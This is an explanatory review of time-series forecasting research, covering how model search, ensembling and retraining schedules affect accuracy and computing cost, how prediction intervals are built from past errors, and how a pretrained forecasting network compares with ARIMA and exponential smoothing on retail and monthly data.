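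Petropoulos and colleagues fitted every combination in their order-8 search, which few users would do. The standard automatic procedure fits a few models, keeps the best, tries its close neighbours and stops when none is better. But in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), even automatic ARIMA ranked below a simple method called Theta that needed about a hundredth as much computing.

The most accurate ARIMA pool's MASE was 1.2% lower than the eight-model ETS pool's, but the ETS pool's interval score was 6% lower than that of any ARIMA pool. For someone who needs intervals, the eight ETS models are a better choice than the 70 ARIMA models and take less than a tenth of the time.

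### Why more searching made the forecasts worse

The full ETS pool did badly mainly because of four models with multiplicative trends, which multiply the level by a growth factor every month. A factor of 1.5 might fit a short burst of growth, but after 18 months it produces a forecast 1,478 times the starting level. Removing the four models accounts for about 95% of the difference in MASE between the full pool and the eight-model pool.

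Such forecasts also explain the interval score of 2,375, which is an average over all series and can be dominated by a few extreme cases. A single series scoring 118 million would be enough to raise the average from 8.3 to 2,375. The score therefore shows a risk of rare, enormous failures but is a poor guide to the typical interval from the full pool.

The same four models are also slow, because no formula exists for their intervals and the software has to simulate many possible futures instead. This simulation was the largest source of computing time in the ETS family, and leaving out the four models cut the total by 37%.

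The problem with large pools of ARIMA models is probably overfitting. AICc penalizes each model for its own parameters but doesn't adjust for the number of candidates. With more candidates, it is more likely that one will fit the random noise in the past data unusually well. Raising the maximum order from 7 to 8 changed the chosen model for 32% of the series and added 136 seconds of computing time per series, yet forecasts got slightly worse on average. Something similar may have happened with ETS, where selection from the full pool gave a model with a trend for 58% of series, compared with 51% for the eight-model pool.

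Overfitting probably harms intervals sooner than point forecasts. A model that fits noise in past data has small past errors, so its intervals are too narrow. The standard ARIMA interval formula also leaves out uncertainty about the estimated coefficients, and larger models have more coefficients. In the experiment, the intervals from every ARIMA pool contained the outcome less often than they should have, and the shortfall was larger for the larger pools. The 95% interval score adds a penalty of 40 units for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

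The time also rises much faster than the number of candidates. The order-8 pool has 33 times as many combinations as the order-2 pool but took almost 1,800 times as long, because models with many seasonal terms are slow to fit.

### LightGBM as a comparison for point forecasts

Petropoulos and colleagues also trained LightGBM, a machine-learning method based on decision trees, as one global model for all the series. Its MASE was 0.921, 2.2% lower than the eight-model ETS pool's and 1.1% lower than the order-4 ARIMA pool's. The paper's text appears to swap these margins. LightGBM produced no intervals, so the experiment can't show whether it would have given better probabilistic forecasts.

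LightGBM took 7.7 seconds per series, 21 times as long as the eight ETS models. The 7.7 seconds include a search over 240 combinations of settings, which probably took most of that time. If a training run with the chosen settings takes ten times as long as the average run in the search, reusing those settings would cut the time to about 0.3 seconds per series, close to that of the eight ETS models. LightGBM's accuracy advantage may depend on the data. In the same paper's test on daily Walmart sales, exponential smoothing was slightly more accurate than a combination of LightGBM models.

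### Searching less often and less precisely

A forecaster who updates forecasts every month doesn't have to choose a new model each time. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, tested this on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 competition, with 36 monthly updates per series and forecasts three months ahead. The policy that required the most computation chose again among up to 12 ETS models at every update. The policies that required less kept the same model for longer but still refitted its parameters every month.

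| New choice of model | Increase in MASE | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0 (baseline) | 100% |
| Every 4 months | 0.00% | 28% |
| Every 8 months | 0.06% | 17% |
| Every 12 months | 0.22% | 11% |
| Never after the first | 0.87% | 6% |

With so many series, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Katz therefore tested whether the differences were small enough to ignore, and set the limit in advance at 0.5% of the baseline's error. Every schedule from 2 to 12 months passed.

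A more elaborate policy compared the current model with its rivals every six months and replaced it early if a rival had done much better on recent data. The best version took 20% of the baseline's time and had a 0.21% higher error. Choosing again every six months took the same time, and its error was only 0.04% higher than the baseline's. When Katz changed the policy so that the comparison only triggered a new search by AICc, it beat a fixed schedule with the same maximum time between searches, but little accuracy was left to gain. These tests scored only point forecasts, and an outdated model might harm prediction intervals more.

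Software can also save time by searching less thoroughly for the best parameters. Petropoulos and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nikolopoulos and Petropoulos that applied simple exponential smoothing to more than 300 monthly series without trend or seasonality. A rough search for the best smoothing parameter, α, gave forecasts that were statistically indistinguishable from those of a full search.

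### Four ways to build a distribution from past errors

By default, most software assumes that forecast errors follow a normal distribution and calculates its spread from a formula. The alternative is to use the errors the model has made. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea back at least to Williams and Goodman in 1971 and compares four versions of it.

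Suppose a model forecasts sales of 200 units next month. Its last 11 errors (actual sales minus forecast), sorted from lowest to highest, were −30, −20, −12, −8, −4, 0, 5, 10, 16, 28 and 50.

**Historical simulation** adds quantiles of these errors to the forecast. The 10% and 90% quantiles are −20 and 28, so the 80% interval runs from 180 to 228. It extends further above the forecast than below it because the model has made larger errors in that direction.

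**Conformal prediction** usually uses absolute errors, which here are 0, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 28, 30 and 50. Their 80% quantile is the ninth value, 28, so the interval is 200 ± 28, or 172 to 228.

Conformal prediction can also guarantee a minimum coverage if the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. The next error then has the same chance of taking any of the 12 positions among the old ones. It will be no larger than the ninth-smallest old error with probability 9/12 (75%), and no larger than the tenth with probability 10/12 (83%). To guarantee 80%, the forecaster has to use the tenth and widen the interval to 200 ± 30. With hundreds of past errors, this correction is tiny. The guarantee fails if errors increase over time, as they often do in a growing business.

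To turn these intervals into quantiles, the forecaster also has to assume that errors are symmetric. With *ŷ* for the point forecast and *Q* for a quantile of the absolute errors, the forecast quantile at level *p* is

$$q_p = \begin{cases} \hat y - Q_{1-2p} & \text{if } p < 0.5 \\ \hat y + Q_{2p-1} & \text{if } p \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Zaborowski and colleagues give the levels of *Q* as 2*p* and 2(1 − *p*). This is probably a misprint, because those levels would put the most extreme quantiles closest to the forecast.

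**Quantile regression** allows the spread to change with the size of the forecast. For each level *p*, it fits a straight line to past pairs of forecasts and outcomes by minimizing the pinball loss:

$$q_p = \beta_{0,p} + \beta_{1,p}\,\hat y$$

If the line for the 90% quantile is 5 + 1.1*ŷ*, forecasts of 200 and 400 have 90% quantiles of 225 and 445, so the margin grows from 25 to 45 units. Because the method fits each line separately, the lines can cross and put the 90% quantile below the 80% one. Zaborowski and colleagues fixed this by sorting the quantiles.

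**GARCH**, a method from finance, allows the spread to change over time. It assumes normal errors and updates their variance σ² after each error ε:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and ω = 40, and the variance is at its long-run value of 400 (a standard deviation of 20). If last month's error was 50, the variance rises to 40 + 0.2 × 2,500 + 0.7 × 400 = 820 (a standard deviation of 28.6), and the 80% interval widens to 163 to 237. The expected spread for later months gradually returns to its usual size.

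All four methods start from the errors of one-month-ahead forecasts, but forecasts for later months are less certain. Zaborowski and colleagues therefore stretched each distribution around its median, using the original model's formula for how uncertainty grows with the horizon. If the formula gives 1.5 times as much spread at six months as at one, a margin of 28 units becomes 42.

### In-sample or out-of-sample errors

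The past errors can be in-sample or out-of-sample. In-sample errors are the differences between past data and the fitted model's values for them. Fitting the model produces these errors without extra computation, but they are often too small because the model was fitted to the same data. To get out-of-sample errors, the forecaster fits the model to the data available up to an early month, forecasts the next month, and repeats this for every month since.

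Zaborowski and colleagues compared the two on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 competition, each with 324 months of data. They forecast the last 12 months of each series at horizons of 1 to 12 months with three models: ETS with its default 15 candidates, automatic ARIMA, and Theta, which combines simple exponential smoothing with part of a linear trend. The table shows the improvement in CRPS over each model's default normal distribution, averaged across horizons.

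| Method | Errors | Theta | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | In-sample | 2.56% | 3.14% | 3.67% |
| | Out-of-sample | 2.33% | 1.79% | 3.37% |
| Historical simulation | In-sample | 3.10% | 3.25% | 3.52% |
| | Out-of-sample | 2.58% | 1.76% | 3.15% |
| Quantile regression | In-sample | 4.59% | 0.52% | 4.53% |
| | Out-of-sample | 3.48% | 2.30% | 3.91% |
| GARCH | In-sample | 2.08% | 0.21% | 2.67% |
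| | Out-of-sample | 1.15% | 0.02% | 1.78% |

Every version improved on the default, and in-sample errors gave the better result in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Part of the reason may be that the rescaling also corrects the overall size of the in-sample errors, so the methods rely on them mainly for the shape of the distribution.

The computing times differ far more than the scores. Zaborowski and colleagues measured the times on 100 series, using one thread of an Apple M2 Pro processor.

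| Model | One ordinary forecast | Forecasts for out-of-sample errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.4 ms | 1.8 s | 214 |
| ETS | 0.45 s | 83 s | 184 |
| ARIMA | 1.1 s | 3.3 min | 180 |

These ratios are roughly 180 to 215 because the model has to forecast 240 past months. Turning in-sample errors into a distribution takes only 0.20 milliseconds per series for conformal prediction or historical simulation, 2.2 for GARCH and 120 for quantile regression. For 100,000 series on one core, ETS forecasts would take 12.5 hours and historical simulation with in-sample errors would add 20 seconds, while out-of-sample errors would take 96 days.

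Historical simulation with in-sample errors is a good default. It improved the CRPS by 3.1% to 3.5% for all three models. Only this method and quantile regression with out-of-sample errors ranked significantly better than the baseline for all three. Quantile regression with in-sample errors improved the CRPS by about one more percentage point or more for Theta and ARIMA. It adds only 11% to the computing time for ARIMA, but makes the whole forecast 15 times slower for Theta.

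The best method also depends on the horizon. GARCH did best at short horizons, but some versions did worse than the baseline at long ones. The advantage of in-sample errors generally grew with the horizon.

### When out-of-sample errors are worth having

Out-of-sample errors take almost no computing time if an organization has kept its old forecasts, because it can subtract them from the actual values and skip the 240 refits. An organization without an archive does most of the computing only once, since each later forecast adds another error. For ETS, 83 seconds spread over five years of monthly updates is 1.4 seconds per update, about three times as long as the forecast itself takes. The forecaster would have to rebuild the archive after a major change to the model.

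Out-of-sample errors did better on average only for quantile regression on ETS forecasts, with a gain of 2.30% compared with 0.52% for in-sample errors. But historical simulation with in-sample errors gained 3.25%, so a user who can choose the method still doesn't need out-of-sample errors. The case for them is stronger at short horizons, since the top-ranked methods for ETS forecasts one and three months ahead both used them.

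They are probably also necessary for models that can almost memorize their training data. The trees in the LightGBM model above had up to 1,024 end points each, so its in-sample errors could be far smaller than its forecast errors. Zaborowski and colleagues tested only three statistical models with few parameters, so their result may not apply to such models.

The comparison has other limits. The out-of-sample versions used 72 fewer errors, because the first forecast needed 72 months of data. Some of those errors also came from models fitted to much shorter histories than the final model, so they may not represent the final model's accuracy. All the series were 27 years long, whereas a company with three years of monthly sales has only 36 in-sample errors, too few to estimate a 1% or 99% quantile reliably.

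### Learning when a forecast is less certain

Historical simulation and conformal prediction give every forecast at the same horizon the same margin, although some situations are much harder to predict than others. Earlier researchers trained small neural networks to recognize the harder situations.

In space weather, running a physical model many times can take too long for real-time forecasts. Camporeale, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models*, instead used the model's single forecast as the mean of a normal distribution and trained a neural network with two small hidden layers to predict the standard deviation from the model's inputs.

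Camporeale and colleagues found that minimizing the CRPS alone was not enough, so they added a second term that measures miscalibration. For a single error ε, the CRPS is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation is about 1.2 times the size of ε. If the network achieved this for every case, all errors would be the same number of standard deviations in size, which is impossible for a calibrated normal distribution.

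On 213,937 measurements of waves in the Earth's radiation belts, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by at most about 7 percentage points. The check covered the whole dataset, including the training data, so calibration on new data could be worse. The method also wasn't compared with a constant spread, so the gain from the network is unclear.

Phipps, Heidrich and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*, removed the assumption of normal errors. Their network learns a reversible transformation between the data and a normal distribution, given information such as the time of day. To make a probabilistic forecast, they transform the point forecast, add random noise to it many times, and reverse the transformation each time to get a sample of possible outcomes.

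They tested this on four hourly datasets covering electricity use, electricity prices and bike rentals, with six different forecasting models. The average improvement in CRPS over a normal distribution based on past errors ranged from 5.7% for regional electricity load to 20.5% for prices. On a desktop computer without a GPU, the network trained much faster than two of the three probabilistic neural networks in the comparison, although the times exclude training the original point-forecasting model.

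These gains are larger than the 3% to 5% on monthly series, but the baselines and data differ. Hourly demand and prices are often much more variable at some times of day than at others, so adjusting the spread can help more. Phipps and colleagues didn't test historical simulation or quantile regression on the same point forecasts, and either might have produced part of the improvement with much less computation. They also warn that their intervals are quite narrow and may need better calibration.

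## Retail sales forecasting: combining and retraining models

A large retailer needs a sales forecast for every product in every store, which can mean a billion series, so even a small reduction in computing per series adds up. Most of the top entries in recent retail forecasting competitions were global models, which learn from many products at once. Users can reduce the computing these models need by combining fewer or faster models and retraining them less often.

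### Daily sales of single products

Most products sell slowly in any one store. Suppose a product sells one unit every two days on average and customers arrive independently. It would sell nothing on 61% of days, one unit on 30% and two or more on 9%. The median is zero, the 90% quantile is one unit and the 95% quantile is two. A store that wants to avoid running out needs the upper quantiles, because it can't decide how many units to keep on the shelf from a point forecast of 0.5.

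The best-known public retail sales data come from the M5 competition. They contain 30,490 daily series from Walmart, covering 3,049 food, household and hobby products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin between 2011 and 2016. They also include prices, promotions and special events. The organisers scored forecasts at 12 levels, from one product in one store up to total sales.

The usual score for point forecasts of these data is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE). It compares a method's errors over the forecast period with the day-to-day changes in past sales:

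$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average squared forecast error}}{\text{average squared day-to-day change in past sales}}}$$

Squared errors suit slow-selling products better than absolute errors do, because absolute errors are lowest when the forecast is the median, and for many products the median is zero every day.

### Why the M5 winner's lead shrank

The winning entry in the M5 competition combined many LightGBM models. Petropoulos and colleagues recount that its error across all 12 levels of aggregation was 22.4% lower than that of exponential smoothing, the best of the organisers' benchmarks. For single products in single stores, its error was only 3.4% lower. Exponential smoothing also beat 92.5% of the 5,507 teams, although it ignores prices and promotions.

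The lead shrank because random variation hides most differences between methods at the level of single products. Suppose 3,049 products each sell one unit a day on average, independently of one another, and a method forecasts 0.9 for each. This mistake raises the typical error for a single product by only 0.5%, because daily sales vary by about one unit anyway. In the store's total, random variation largely cancels out while the mistakes add up, so the typical error rises from 55 units to 310.

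A better model therefore helps much more with planning a warehouse's total deliveries than with stocking one shelf. But the shelf forecasts take most of the computing because there are so many of them.

### Exponential smoothing and LightGBM on Walmart's data

Petropoulos and colleagues compared the two approaches over a year of M5 data. They kept the 28,298 series with more than two years of history, forecast the next 28 days, moved forward 28 days and repeated this 13 times, refitting every model each time.

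Petropoulos and colleagues based their LightGBM combination closely on the winning entry. It used 110 models: 10 for individual stores, 30 for categories within a store and 70 for departments within a store. Each forecast was the average of the three models that covered the product. The winner had also used a second version of each model that fed its own forecasts back in as inputs. Petropoulos and colleagues left out these versions because they took more computing and made little difference to accuracy in early tests.

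For exponential smoothing, days with zero sales rule out all multiplicative models, leaving six candidates in the full pool and four in the reduced one.

| Method | RMSSE | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM combination | 0.717 | 0.710 |
| Exponential smoothing, six candidates | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| Exponential smoothing, four candidates | 0.714 | 0.416 |

The three methods are almost equally accurate, and the four-candidate pool took 41% less time than LightGBM. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest two reasons why LightGBM lost the small lead it had in the competition. The competition gave more weight to products with higher sales, while this test weighted all series equally. The competition also covered only one 28-day period, so the winner's lead may be partly specific to that period.

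The test scored only point forecasts. For slow sellers, the normal distribution that exponential smoothing software uses by default is a poor choice because it gives substantial probability to negative sales. A retailer would probably do better by adding quantiles of past errors to the point forecast and setting any negative results to zero.

### How much money the faster method saves

Petropoulos and colleagues then scaled these times up to the whole company, assuming 200,000 products in each of 5,000 stores (a billion series) and a cloud price of $0.05 per CPU-hour. At 0.710 seconds per series, LightGBM would take about 197,000 CPU-hours.

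| Method | CPU-hours per cycle | Cost per cycle | Cost per year, weekly | Cost per year, daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM combination | 197,000 | $9,850 | $512,000 | $3.6 million |
| Exponential smoothing, six candidates | 168,000 | $8,400 | $437,000 | $3.1 million |
| Exponential smoothing, four candidates | 116,000 | $5,800 | $302,000 | $2.1 million |

Switching from LightGBM to the four-candidate pool would save about $211,000 a year with weekly forecasts and $1.5 million with daily ones. This is very little for a company with annual revenue of more than $600 billion. Even with daily forecasts, the saving is about 0.15 cents a year for each product in each store. LightGBM would have been worth the extra computing if it had improved stocking decisions by more than that, but in this test it was no more accurate.

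Other costs may matter more than the cloud bill. To finish a cycle in eight hours overnight, the company would need about 24,700 processor cores for LightGBM and 14,400 for the smaller pool. Someone also has to maintain the 110 LightGBM models, and the salaries of one or two specialists would equal the whole saving from weekly forecasts.

The estimates for online sales are much larger but rest on weaker assumptions. Walmart's website offers about 100 million products to 40,000 postal areas, which could produce 4 trillion series. If 1% of these needed daily forecasts, the savings would be 40 times as large, or up to $59 million a year. Petropoulos and colleagues also estimate that the smaller pool would avoid about 108,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. However, they based this figure on the earlier monthly experiment, where reducing the pool from 19 candidates to eight cut computing time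 by 0.9 seconds per series. On Walmart's daily data, the cut was only 0.19 seconds, so the reduction in emissions would probably be about a fifth as large.

### Combining fast models or accurate ones

Averaging several models' forecasts often improves accuracy, but it takes more computing because the user has to run every model. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, tested ten global models and eight combinations of them, some made up of the most accurate models and others of the fastest. A companion study, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (Zanotti, 2025), reports each model's scores and computing times separately.

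Both studies used M5 and VN1, a dataset from a competition in October 2024. VN1 contains weekly sales from 2020 to 2024 for 15,053 products, which 46 retailers with 328 warehouses sold mostly online in the United States. The models forecast 28 days ahead on M5 and 13 weeks ahead on VN1. Zanotti tested them over a full year.

The ten models were linear regression, four methods based on decision trees (random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), and five neural networks. The neural networks included a simple one called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and two designed for forecasting, NBEATSx and NHITS. Random forest and one of the neural networks took too long to run on M5. Zanotti used conformal prediction to build the quantile forecasts from past errors, at 14 levels from 0.5% to 99.5%.

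In the first version of *The cost of ensembling*, from June 2025, combining the four fastest models on M5 gave a lower quantile loss than combining the four most accurate (0.218 against 0.249). It also took less computing time over the year, 54,797 seconds against 92,445. The revised version, which Zanotti posted a month later, scales the quantile loss by how much each series usually changes, and the difference in loss almost disappears.

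| M5, retrained weekly | Scaled quantile loss | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost alone | 0.245 | 15,417 |
| Four fastest combined | 0.242 | 54,797 |
| Four most accurate combined | 0.241 | 92,445 |

The separate models' computing times suggest which ones were in each combination. CatBoost, linear regression, XGBoost and the MLP are the four fastest, and their times add up to 54,795 seconds. XGBoost, LightGBM, linear regression and NBEATSx have the lowest point errors, and their times add up to 92,443 seconds. So the two combinations share two of their four models, which helps to explain their similar scores. Zanotti also appears to have chosen the "most accurate" models by point error, since linear regression ranks third on that measure but sixth of eight on quantile loss.

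The comparison with XGBoost alone is the most useful for a retailer. Together, the four fastest models lowered the loss by 1.2% and took 3.6 times as much computing, while the four most accurate lowered it by 1.6% and took six times as much. The XGBoost figures come from the companion study, but the matching times suggest that both studies used the same runs.

Zanotti concludes that two or three models are often enough. A standard formula shows why. If *m* models have unbiased errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the variance of the average's error is

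$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, combining two models lowers the typical error by 5.1%, three by 6.9% and four by 7.8%. An unlimited number would lower it by 10.6%. For slow-selling products, the correlation is probably much higher than 0.8, because every model fails to predict the same random purchases. This may be why the gains on M5 were so small.

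### Why the two scores disagreed on VN1

On VN1, the first version of the study found that combinations of fast models had high point errors but low quantile losses. The revised version found that they did badly on both measures. Scaling probably explains most of the mismatch between the two measures in the first version.

The RMSSE is a scaled score, so every product counts equally. An unscaled quantile loss is in units sold, so the products with the highest sales dominate the average. Suppose a model forecasts five units a week too many for a product whose sales usually change by 0.1 units from week to week. The error is 50 times the usual change, which is enough to make an average of scaled scores much worse. In an unscaled average, the same error counts for less than a miss of 100 units on a product that sells 1,000. A model that fails on slow sellers can therefore have a good unscaled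 quantile loss and a very bad RMSSE.

The separate models' results show where the fast combinations went wrong:

| VN1, retrained weekly | RMSSE | Scaled quantile loss | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 7.564 | 4.905 | 236 |
| XGBoost | 1.898 | 1.503 | 530 |
| CatBoost | 6.384 | 4.945 | 805 |
| MLP | 1.554 | 0.806 | 962 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 1.960 | 0.891 | 1,127 |
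| NBEATSx | 1.704 | 0.991 | 1,244 |
| NHITS | 1.705 | 0.992 | 1,251 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 1.960 | 0.892 | 1,284 |
| LightGBM | 3.540 | 2.318 | 7,824 |
| Random forest | 1.871 | 1.220 | 24,862 |

The four fastest models include the two worst, linear regression and CatBoost. If two of four models forecast 40 units too many, their average forecast is 20 units too high even when the other two are exactly right. Anyone who chooses models for speed should first drop those that do far worse than the rest on held-out data.

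Choosing models only for accuracy can also waste computing time. The four models with the lowest point errors would take 28,319 seconds in total, and random forest accounts for 88% of that. Replacing random forest with XGBoost, whose point error is only 1.4% higher, would cut the total to 3,987 seconds. The MLP by itself had the best result on both scores and took 962 seconds.

These results also show that something went wrong in training several of the models. The convolutional and recurrent networks have exactly the same RMSSE, which doesn't change with the retraining schedule, probably because both learned to produce almost the same constant forecast. Yet they have the second- and third-best quantile losses, far ahead of LightGBM, which was among the top methods in the VN1 competition. Zanotti notes that VN1 offered no reference settings for the models and no data on promotions or events.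 Better tuning could change the ranking a lot, so the M5 results are a more reliable guide.

### Retraining less often

In the companion study, the models produced a new forecast every day on M5 and every week on VN1, using the latest sales as inputs. Zanotti varied only the retraining schedule, trying ten for each dataset, from weekly retraining to a single training run for the whole year.

| M5 | Quantile loss: weekly | Every 30 days | Once | Seconds: weekly | Every 30 days | Once |
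|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.254 | 15,417 | 4,413 | 1,160 |
| LightGBM | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.252 | 44,428 | 13,245 | 4,256 |
| Linear regression | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.274 | 11,372 | 3,275 | 964 |
| MLP | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.277 | 17,583 | 12,219 | 10,639 |
| NBEATSx | 0.262 | 0.269 | 0.276 | 21,226 | 13,583 | 11,265 |

For XGBoost, retraining every 30 days instead of every week cut computing time by 71% and raised the quantile loss by 0.8%. Training only once cut the time by 92% and raised the loss by 3.7%. The choice of model mattered more than the schedule. XGBoost trained once had a lower loss than any neural network retrained every week, and it took about a fifteenth as long as the fastest network.

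For most models, point forecasts didn't get worse with less frequent retraining. XGBoost's RMSSE was 0.738 with weekly retraining and 0.736 with a single training run. In Zanotti's tests on M5, the schedules didn't differ significantly on point error. Retraining every month or two didn't significantly worsen quantile loss, but less frequent schedules did.

Retraining less often saved the neural networks less time because they spend most of their computing time on other work. The weekly schedule has 52 training runs and the least frequent has one, so dividing the difference between their total times by 51 gives the time for one run. By this calculation, XGBoost takes 280 seconds to train once and 880 seconds for everything else in the year, mainly producing forecasts. The MLP trains in 136 seconds but takes about 10,500 for everything else, so training it only once would save just 39% of the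 weekly schedule's time. A retailer that forecast once a week would do much less inference, so retraining less often would save a larger share of its computing time.

On VN1, most models had slightly lower quantile loss when they were retrained every few weeks than every week. Retraining every four weeks took 73% less time on average. With a single training run, the MLP's loss was 5% higher than with weekly retraining, and random forest's was 9% higher. NBEATSx improved by 17% when it was retrained every 13 weeks. Such a large gain from using older data suggests its training was unstable, so the result doesn't show that older models are better.

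Retraining less often could also make LightGBM faster than exponential smoothing in the Walmart comparison, where Petropoulos and colleagues retrained it for every forecast cycle. In Zanotti's test with weekly retraining, training took about 92% of LightGBM's time. If the share in the Walmart test was 90%, retraining every third cycle would cut LightGBM's time from 0.710 to about 0.28 seconds per series, compared with 0.416 for exponential smoothing. Exponential smoothing could become faster too, since Katz showed on monthly data that it can keep the same model for several cycles.

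### Why quantile forecasts get worse first

Zanotti also found the best retraining schedule for each series, averaging over all models. For point forecasts, the best interval between training runs was typically three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1. For quantile forecasts, it was about two weeks on M5 and four weeks on VN1. The differences between schedules are so small that the best one for a single series may often be a matter of chance, but on both datasets the best interval was typically shorter for quantile forecasts than for point forecasts.

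A likely reason is that the point forecast keeps adapting between training runs, while the margins around it don't. Suppose a product's sales double after the last training run. The model uses recent sales as an input, so its point forecast soon catches up. Random variation in daily sales also rises, by about 41% if sales follow a Poisson distribution. Margins based on errors from before the last training run are then too narrow. For roughly normal errors, they raise the expected pinball loss by 8% at the 90% quantile and 24% at the 97.5% quantile, compared with up-to-date margins. The RMSSE doesn't reflect this problem because it measures only the accuracy of the point forecast.

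If this explanation is right, a retailer that keeps its old forecasts could use their errors to update the margins every week and retrain the model only every few months. This would solve the problem with less computation than frequent retraining. Zanotti didn't test this approach.

Another weakness of the margins was the short period Zanotti used to calculate them, which was four times the forecast horizon on M5 and twice the horizon on VN1. Without overlapping forecasts, this gives only four past errors on M5 and two on VN1 for each product at each step ahead. The highest coverage that can be guaranteed is 80% with four errors and 67% with two, so the 99% intervals were probably unreliable. Pooling the scaled errors of similar products would provide many more errors.

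The main alternative is to train a model to forecast quantiles directly, as the top entries in the M5 competition for probabilistic forecasts did. Zanotti rejected this because it can require a separate model for each quantile. With 14 quantiles, each retraining of XGBoost would take about 65 minutes instead of five, though the extra hour might well be acceptable with monthly retraining. Forecasting quantiles directly might be more accurate for slow sellers, whose sales distributions are far from symmetric, but neither study compared the two approaches.

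### When demand changes

The case for infrequent retraining depends on fairly stable demand. Zanotti found no strong trends or sudden shifts in M5 or VN1, and the M5 data end in 2016, well before the pandemic changed what people bought. The averages also exclude the series with the most extreme scores, about 0.5% of the total, which may include the products that old models forecast worst.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Zanotti cites a 2024 study by Spiliotis and Petropoulos, which found that updating exponential smoothing models less often didn't make them less accurate. *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage* (2021) found that daily retraining halved the percentage error of an ARIMA model and also greatly improved lasso, a form of linear regression. Random forest and a recurrent network were less sensitive to the retraining schedule, so the right interval depends on the model as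 well as the data.

Zanotti suggests monitoring forecast errors and retraining when they pass a threshold. This would use little computing in stable periods and respond quickly to a change in demand, but Zanotti tested only fixed schedules. For probabilistic forecasts, a retailer should monitor coverage as well as point errors, because the margins may become outdated before the point forecasts do.

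The savings in dollars are less certain than the savings in time. Zanotti scaled the M5 computing times up to a billion series and assumed a price of $3.50 an hour for a machine with one GPU and six CPU cores. At that price, a year of XGBoost forecasts costs about $530,000 with weekly retraining and $152,000 with retraining every 30 days. Petropoulos and colleagues assumed $0.05 per CPU-hour, or $0.30 an hour for six cores, which is less than a tenth of Zanotti's price. XGBoost can run without a GPU, so a retailer could probably pay much less than Zanotti's estimate.

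Both calculations also assume that the amount of computing grows in proportion to the number of series. This is reasonable for exponential smoothing, which fits a separate model to each series. But a retailer can train a global model on a sample of its products and apply it to the rest, so training for a billion series could cost far less than estimated. Inference would then account for most of the cost, and retraining less often would save much less money.

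## Pre-trained time-series models compared with models fitted to the data

A retailer can train one global model on a sample of its products and apply it to the rest. Pre-trained time-series models extend this approach by training one network on a very large and varied collection of series. Users then apply the network to their own data without fitting or tuning it, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Every forecast requires a pass through a network with millions of parameters, but in several recent tests this took less time than fitting a statistical model and gave slightly better forecasts. On other data, a formula that takes a few milliseconds to compute was at least as accurate.

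### How the model forecasts a new series

*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes TimesFM-3, a model with about 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. Suppose a user has 96 months of sales data and wants a forecast for the next 12 months.

1. The software rescales the series, so that the network can treat a product selling 10 units a month and one selling 10,000 in the same way.
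2. It cuts the 96 months into three patches of 32 months and turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.
3. The network passes these lists through 20 layers. A calculation called attention combines information from different patches, such as the heights of successive December peaks.
4. The network outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for every future month. One pass produces all 108 numbers.
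5. The software reverses the rescaling.

None of these steps changes the network's parameters. The developers set them during pre-training by having the network forecast parts of known series and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. TimesFM-3's training data contain more than a trillion observations and include Wikipedia page views, Google search volumes and artificial series.

The widest interval the nine quantiles give is 80%, so a shop that wants to stock enough to meet the 95% quantile of demand has to estimate that quantile another way.

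### Why a large network can be faster than ARIMA

A pass through such a network takes roughly two operations per parameter for each patch, so three patches take about 2 billion operations. Automatic ARIMA has only a handful of parameters per series, but it has to search for them. If it tries 30 candidate models and 200 sets of coefficients for each, it works through the 96 months 6,000 times, one month after another. The network runs once, and most of its arithmetic is in a few large matrix multiplications that a processor can split into parts and compute in parallel.

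Ebrahim and colleagues timed both approaches on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations:

| Method | Hardware | Milliseconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | One CPU core | 2.8 |
| Theta | One CPU core | 9.1 |
| TimesFM-3 | One consumer GPU, in batches | 24.9 |
| TimesFM-3 | CPU, 12 threads | 47.1 |
| AutoETS | One CPU core | 106.7 |
| AutoARIMA | One CPU core | 2,369.7 |

On the GPU, TimesFM-3 was 95 times as fast as AutoARIMA. On the CPU it was 50 times as fast, but it used 12 threads. Its total processor time there was 565 milliseconds per series, about a quarter as much as AutoARIMA and five times as much as AutoETS. So it saves time mainly by avoiding ARIMA's long search, and a user could also avoid most of that search by limiting the order of the ARIMA model, as in the earlier monthly experiment.

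Loading TimesFM-3 takes another 2 to 4 seconds, so for a single series AutoARIMA would finish at about the same time or sooner. Once loaded, TimesFM-3 occupies about 1.3 gigabytes of memory.

### Daily electricity use in 38 homes

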